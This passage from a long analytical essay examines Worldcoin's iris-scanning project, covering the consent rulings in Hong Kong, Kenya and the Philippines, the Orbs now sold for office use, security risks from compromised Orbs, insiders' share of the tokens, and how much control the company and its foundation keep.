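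Worldcoin issued the token in July 2023. Quartz reported that Kenyans who had joined in 2021 then had $132 in their accounts, several times what Worldcoin had first offered. That counts in the company's favour, although some test users had lost their accounts or tokens during an app upgrade. But the later gain doesn't fix the problem with users' consent, since neither they nor Worldcoin could have known in 2021 how the token would turn out.

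Blania also had a practical reason for going to so many countries. He told BuzzFeed News that the company wanted to see how Orbs coped with Kenya's heat and Norway's cold, and that in 40-degree weather the reflections on the Orb were like nothing the team had seen in its German office. Worldcoin added that it wanted a sample representative of the world. Guo and Renaldi counted 14 developing countries among the 24 where it had scanned people. That proportion isn't suspicious in itself, since most people live in developing countries. But Worldcoin could have tested Orbs in hot weather on volunteers who knew they were taking part in a test.

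### Hong Kong, Kenya and the Philippines

Regulators and a court later took up many of the same complaints. In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner's office, PCPD (2024), found that Worldcoin had scanned the faces and irises of 8,302 people, that collecting the images was "unnecessary and excessive", and that the data had been collected unfairly. Sikder (2024) reported in *Worldcoin’s Operation in Hot Water* that the privacy notice had no Chinese version two years after the company had promised translations. Hong Kong is rich, so the difficulty of working in remote villages can't explain the missing translation. The commissioner ordered Worldcoin to stop scanning.

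Blania told BuzzFeed News that his company did a "very big legal deep dive" before entering a country, but Kenya's data commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, said in the same article that her office "was not aware" that Worldcoin was collecting Kenyans' biometric data. In June 2022 her office directed the company to restrict its data processing, and the company replied that it would carry on. After Kenya suspended the project in 2023, Blania said that World ID was "built for privacy" and that he looked forward to resuming operations.

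Five Kenyan civil society groups went to court that August. They argued in their application, AfriCOG's *Judicial Review Application No E119 of 2023* (2024), that Worldcoin had induced consent with tokens worth about 7,000 shillings, or $50. The High Court ruled in their favour on 5 May 2025. According to Kenya Law's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), it held that the consent was "neither free, specific, nor informed".

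The published summary of the court's holdings says that the tokens "raised concerns" about whether consent was voluntary, and lists them alongside vague disclosures and operators who installed the app and accepted the terms on users' behalf. That last practice would invalidate consent even if Worldcoin had paid nothing. The court also found that the company had started without valid registration and had failed to carry out a required assessment of the privacy risks. CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, summarizes the ruling more broadly, roughly as a ban on paying for biometric data.

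The court ordered the data destroyed. On 20 January 2026, Kenya's data commissioner confirmed that the company had deleted all of it, according to Techweez (2026).

The Philippine privacy commission went furthest on payment. In October 2025 it ordered Tools for Humanity to stop, after concluding that the tokens were "undue influence" and made users' consent invalid, as Torpey reported. It also thought that rewards for referring other people exploited "socioeconomic vulnerabilities". World said it would appeal. A company representative told Biometric Update, "We don't store, sell, or purchase biometric data," and said the system deletes images within seconds. If that is accurate, World had fixed much of what was wrong with the field tests, but people still received tokens for being scanned, and deleting the images afterwards doesn't make their decision to be scanned any freer.

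Blania said at the 2025 conference covered by IAPP that companies should work closely with regulators, and that regulators needed more engineers who could understand the technology. Engineers would help with questions such as whether a split iris code is still personal data, but regulators don't need them to check whether a form is in the right language.

### An Orb at the office

In June 2026, Tools for Humanity announced that it was shifting its focus to security for businesses and planned to cut back in most of its markets, Biometric Update reported. In October, Blania presented a set of World ID products for financial firms. One puts a "Human" badge on a participant's picture in a Zoom call after comparing the face in the video with a new selfie and with the image from the Orb. Torpey quotes sales material that offers to "set up an Orb at your office". Bain Capital and VanEck Funds are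 among the first firms involved, and financial firms plan to keep Orbs in their offices for employees who haven't been scanned.

These employees are unlikely to need $20, and they can presumably read the consent form. The firms have a better reason to want the scan than Worldcoin had in 2021, because criminals used deepfakes on a video call to steal $25.6 million from the engineering company Arup.

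But refusing may be harder for an employee than for someone in Nairobi, who could turn down Worldcoin's offer and be no worse off than before. An employee who turns down the Orb still has to work for the person who installed it. Torpey doesn't report that any firm will make the scan compulsory, but everyone on a call can see who has a badge, so after a few weeks of meetings it will be easy to work out who refused. An employer that wanted real consent would have to offer another way to earn the same badge.

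## Who controls the system

A firm that puts an Orb in its office has no say in what counts as a valid scan, and neither do the employees it scans. Critics called this centralization, but they used the word for several complaints: that one database held all the iris codes, that insiders kept a large block of tokens, that one company made the hardware, and that the same company set the rules. Addressing one complaint can leave the others unresolved. For example, splitting the iris codes between two companies doesn't change who builds the Orbs.

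### One database

Bryan Ford runs a laboratory for decentralized systems at EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. In 2008 he wrote one of the pioneering papers on proof of personhood. He told BuzzFeed News in 2022 that solving proof of personhood while protecting privacy would be a significant advance, but he considered a giant central store of irises and iris codes a massive invasion of privacy.

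Worldcoin replied that if collecting images of people with their consent invaded their privacy, then so did the UN, the biometric identification company CLEAR, and India's national biometric identity system, Aadhaar. These were odd examples to choose, because Indian privacy advocates have long called Aadhaar a privacy nightmare, and some critics would agree that it invades privacy. Indian voters can also remove the government that runs Aadhaar. Worldcoin also assumed that people had consented, which was itself in dispute.

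In late 2023 Blania spoke at the OpenAI Forum, an event series run by Altman's other company. He said the Orb sent each iris code to "a centralized backend", which would at some point become a blockchain. That would end the company's sole control of the database, but anyone can copy a public blockchain, and anyone who could also scan your iris could then check whether you had signed up. Decentralizing the database would therefore have strengthened Snowden's objection.

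Worldcoin instead split the codes between two companies that both took instructions from its foundation. World has since introduced a newer version of the method, but the newsletter Pleasure to Burn reported in *Do you trust Sam Altman's "orb" to assign you a biometric digital ID?* that it still runs on Amazon's servers, as the first version did. Organizations that use the same cloud provider can remain independent of each other, but the shared provider gives an intruder or a court one obvious place to start.

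### One compromised Orb

Every Orb contains a private key and uses it to sign the iris codes it sends. The server accepts codes signed with this key, so whoever controls the key can register people who don't exist.

Blania responded in 2021 by securing the Orb's supply chain. He told CoinDesk that a "very big international manufacturer" would build about 50,000 Orbs a year at a plant in Germany. When the reporter asked whether the manufacturer was Chinese, he said "Definitely not", partly for security reasons. But a secure factory couldn't protect Orbs after they left it, and Worldcoin gave them to contractors who were paid for each sign-up. One operator told BuzzFeed News about repeatedly scanning some 20 friends in a single night to raise the number of sign-ups. Blania said that repeated sign-ups had "definitely" occurred and that some early prototypes hadn't worked properly.

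Ford said that "basically no hardware is reliably unhackable". Blania conceded in the same article that "there has never been an uncracked hardware device", and said that Worldcoin was building fraud detection to identify compromised Orbs.

Suppose a thief extracts the key from one Orb in July 2023, just after the launch. She can then make up an iris code without scanning anyone's eyes, sign it with the stolen key, and send it to the server with a public key of her own. The check for duplicates lets the made-up code through because it looks like a new person's.

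The thief can then claim a welcome grant for each person she invents. CoinDesk's *Worldcoin Releases Tokenomics, Report Geofenced for Some Countries* (2023) describes the grant as 25 WLD, worth about $69 at the launch-day price of about $2.76 reported by Fortune (2023). If she keeps to the operators' old target of 500 sign-ups a week, she collects about $34,500 weekly without her sign-up rate looking unusual. She also keeps the accounts, which she can use to vote many times or get around bans.

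Fraud detection would probably catch a thief who registered 10,000 people overnight. Once the project knows an Orb is bad, it can stop accepting that Orb's signatures. Blania said at the OpenAI Forum that the project could also cancel World IDs that came from a bad Orb. But if the Orb had registered real people before the theft, the project would have to cancel their IDs too or work out exactly when the thief got the key. Cancelling IDs also wouldn't recover tokens the thief had already sold.

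Ford also worried that hackers could get into the database through the Orbs. In Worldcoin's published sign-up procedure, Orbs send codes to the server but don't receive other people's, so one stolen key shouldn't expose everybody. But Roberts (2023), in *Worldcoin's eye-scanning orb seems scary as hell*, suggested that a corrupt insider could modify an Orb to record personal information during the scan, and the person being scanned would have no way to tell.

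Blania said the attacks so far had been less sophisticated than he expected. He said that, leaving aside "super crazy attacks" that require a full laboratory, nobody had broken the hardware. People who tried to fool the cameras mostly showed them dogs, sometimes rotated. He expected attacks to become more sophisticated as the system came to hold more money.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, the blockchain Worldcoin built its system on, was worried about the people in charge as well as outsiders. In *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023), he wrote that nobody could verify that an Orb had no backdoor, so the foundation could create as many fake identities as it liked. Fraud detection does little to prevent this because the organizations under suspicion run it.

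Blania proposed publishing the designs and paying audit firms around the world to check Orbs and disable bad ones. Buterin, who discussed the essay with the Worldcoin team beforehand, compared such a scheme to international inspection of nuclear sites. He thought even a very imperfect version could greatly reduce the number of fake Orbs.

Using several manufacturers would end the reliance on one, but each new manufacturer would add risk, because a single dishonest or hacked one could issue unlimited false identities. Buterin suggested that people should be able to prove which manufacturer's Orb, and ideally which individual Orb, had registered them. The project could then reject a manufacturer if necessary. Somebody would still have to decide when to do that, and the decision could wipe out millions of accounts.

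### The insiders' share

Blania told CoinDesk in 2021 that there would be 10 billion tokens. Worldcoin would distribute 8 billion around the world and reserve 2 billion for investors and the planned foundation. Quiroz-Gutierrez described the same 2 billion as funding for Orb production and initial development.

Morris called this a "premine" in CoinDesk and considered it one of the biggest warning signs that a project exists to enrich insiders. He pointed out that insiders can often sell such tokens sooner than investors can sell shares in a start-up. If Worldcoin sold tokens for ordinary money to pay its bills, the sales would also lower the value of the tokens people had received for their scans.

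Worldcoin would have needed a donor to pay for the Orbs if it had given away every token. Blania told BuzzFeed News that the company planned to make money mainly from a rise in the token's price, which he expected as more people received it. Clark and Jin reported for The Information that investors in the $100 million funding round of 2022 were buying tokens. The round valued the whole supply at $3 billion, or 30 cents a token.

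By the launch in July 2023, the insiders' share had grown from 20% to 25%, which moved 500 million tokens from the public to insiders. Investors would get 13.5%, the initial development team 9.8%, and a reserve 1.7%. The project said development had been more "complex and costly" than expected, and also blamed the market. Worldcoin locked up the investors' and team's tokens for the first year and planned to release them gradually over the following two, which answered part of Morris's complaint.

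The remaining 75% was for the "community", which included more than just users. The foundation aimed to give users 6 billion of these 7.5 billion tokens, or 60% of the total supply, over 15 years. A few months after the launch, Blania told the OpenAI Forum that 80% would go to users. This was close to what he had said in 2021, but it no longer matched the allocation.

Morris's prediction about sales also came true, at least partly. In March 2026, World Assets, the foundation's subsidiary, sold about 239 million WLD to four buyers for $65 million, according to Value the Markets' *World Foundation Closes $65 Million in WLD Token Sales Through OTC Transactions*. Some of the money was for making Orbs. The average price was about 27 cents, a little less than investors paid in 2022.

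### Another middleman

Snowden's objection to central control went beyond the hardware and the tokens. In a post quoted by AMBCrypto, he wrote that people wanted to deal with each other without companies or governments in between, and he advised Worldcoin, "Don't insert yourself as another one." Altman's reply to Snowden was about privacy. A zero-knowledge proof can prevent a middleman from seeing what people do with their money, but the middleman can still refuse them access. Anyone Worldcoin wrongly rejected as a duplicate would have to complain to the project itself.

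EPIC warned on launch day that the project would put Tools for Humanity "at the center of digital governance". It also objected to Worldcoin's ambition to supply everyone's standard online identity and a worldwide currency "without democratic buy-in at the start". Blania always answered that control would pass to others later. But by then, if the plan worked, billions of people would already depend on a system whose basic design they had never voted on.

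Buterin published his essay the same day and was more sympathetic. He wrote that power could concentrate in whoever settles disputes at the top, in the makers of special hardware, and in secret algorithms used to determine who is a real person. Nearly every proof-of-personhood system has the dispute problem, but the hardware problem is unusually large for Worldcoin because it depends on the Orb.

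However, he thought that storing only iris codes gave people enough privacy, and that Worldcoin protected privacy much better than some of its rivals. Proof of Humanity, for example, requires people to post a public video of themselves. Overall, he rated systems with special scanners "fairly high" for privacy and "fairly low" for decentralization. He also believed that having no proof of personhood was risky. If one person can pretend to be ten thousand, online votes go to whoever can afford the most accounts, and websites fall back on government ID.

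Buterin preferred to combine methods. Special scanners could register the first tens of millions of people, who would then vouch for others, and the system could gradually rely more on vouching. Blania told the OpenAI Forum that he fundamentally agreed and had people working on it. But he was more pessimistic because he expected AI agents to build up convincing reputations very quickly, and he called it "a losing game". If he is right, World will still need Orbs, so it will still matter who makes them.

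Blania also argued that governments couldn't run such a system, since they might attack it for geopolitical reasons. "Decentralized systems are the only answer we have," he said. The risk of such attacks is a good reason not to hand the database to a government, and also a reason not to leave the system with one company, which a government can pressure or take to court.

### What Blania promised

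In April 2022, BuzzFeed News reported that Blania had promised that Worldcoin would eventually become a nonprofit foundation and would open-source all its technology "in the coming weeks".

Worldcoin's *A primer on decentralization at Worldcoin* explained that the company had published the Orb's hardware design and some of the protocol's code before the 2023 launch. The Orb's licence prohibited uses such as mass surveillance, and Buterin noted that it wouldn't count as open source for another four years. At the OpenAI Forum, about a year and a half after his promise, Blania acknowledged that the company had not yet published everything. He said it was still testing the security-critical parts of the hardware and planned to release them later that year.

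The project later released the Orb's core software and some of the code for the chip that stores its signing key, according to Blockworks' *Worldcoin continues gradual open sourcing by sharing Orb core code*. At that point the World App and the service that checks for duplicates were still closed source. Tools for Humanity now describes the software that protects the split iris codes as open source too. So Blania delivered much of what he promised, but over years rather than weeks. Someone would still have to inspect a particular Orb to confirm that it runs the published code.

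The project has a worse record on bringing in other manufacturers. According to the primer, other companies would also make Orbs. In December 2023, Blania and Remco Bloemen, the foundation's head of protocol, described a future in which Tools for Humanity would be one of many manufacturers and some people could prove they were human without an iris scan. Schwartz (2023) reported in *The Sam Altman–backed crypto project Worldcoin announces plans for decentralization* that Blania gave no timeline because the people involved disagreed about what decentralization meant. The project did offer $5 million in grants to outside developers.

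At least two years later, Pleasure to Burn found that World's website still described the Orb as "built by Tools for Humanity". In its own list of risks, World said the project relied on the company for manufacturing. A link meant to lead to the privacy policies of companies building Orbs led back to the same page.

The foundation Blania had wanted was set up in 2022 and took over the protocol before the launch, though Tools for Humanity kept a permanent, free licence to use the technology it transferred. Blania told the OpenAI Forum that the foundation held all the intellectual property and that he didn't control it. This may be true, but the two organizations were close. Schwartz found that two of the foundation's three directors had been early employees of Tools for Humanity, and Bloemen had worked there as well.

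By October 2024 the foundation had four directors, one of them a professional director based in the Cayman Islands. Biometric Update's *World rebrand comes with governance shuffle, promise of decentralized ownership* found that none of the four had demonstrable expertise in ethics or governance. Tools for Humanity now wanted to be called a "contributor", although it still made the Orbs and owned the World App.

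The foundation has real power because it manages the project's tokens and finances. Crowdfund Insider's *World Foundation Remains Focused on Building WLD-Native Economy Across World Protocol* reports that the foundation is responsible for funding the project, whose costs include operators' pay and grants. In July 2026 the foundation announced a $52.5 million funding round, according to Eightco (2026), one of the investors. By then Orbs had verified more than 18 million people.

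Users have much less power. The plan is for them to make decisions through a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group that typically governs itself by votes on a blockchain. Under the World Foundation's published rules, a DAO can make recommendations, and the directors must use their "best efforts" to carry them out unless this conflicts with the law or their duties to the foundation. The foundation has no members or shareholders who could vote the directors out. World's white paper, as quoted by Pleasure to Burn, says the last stage of decentralization will still require changes to the project's technology, operations and governance.
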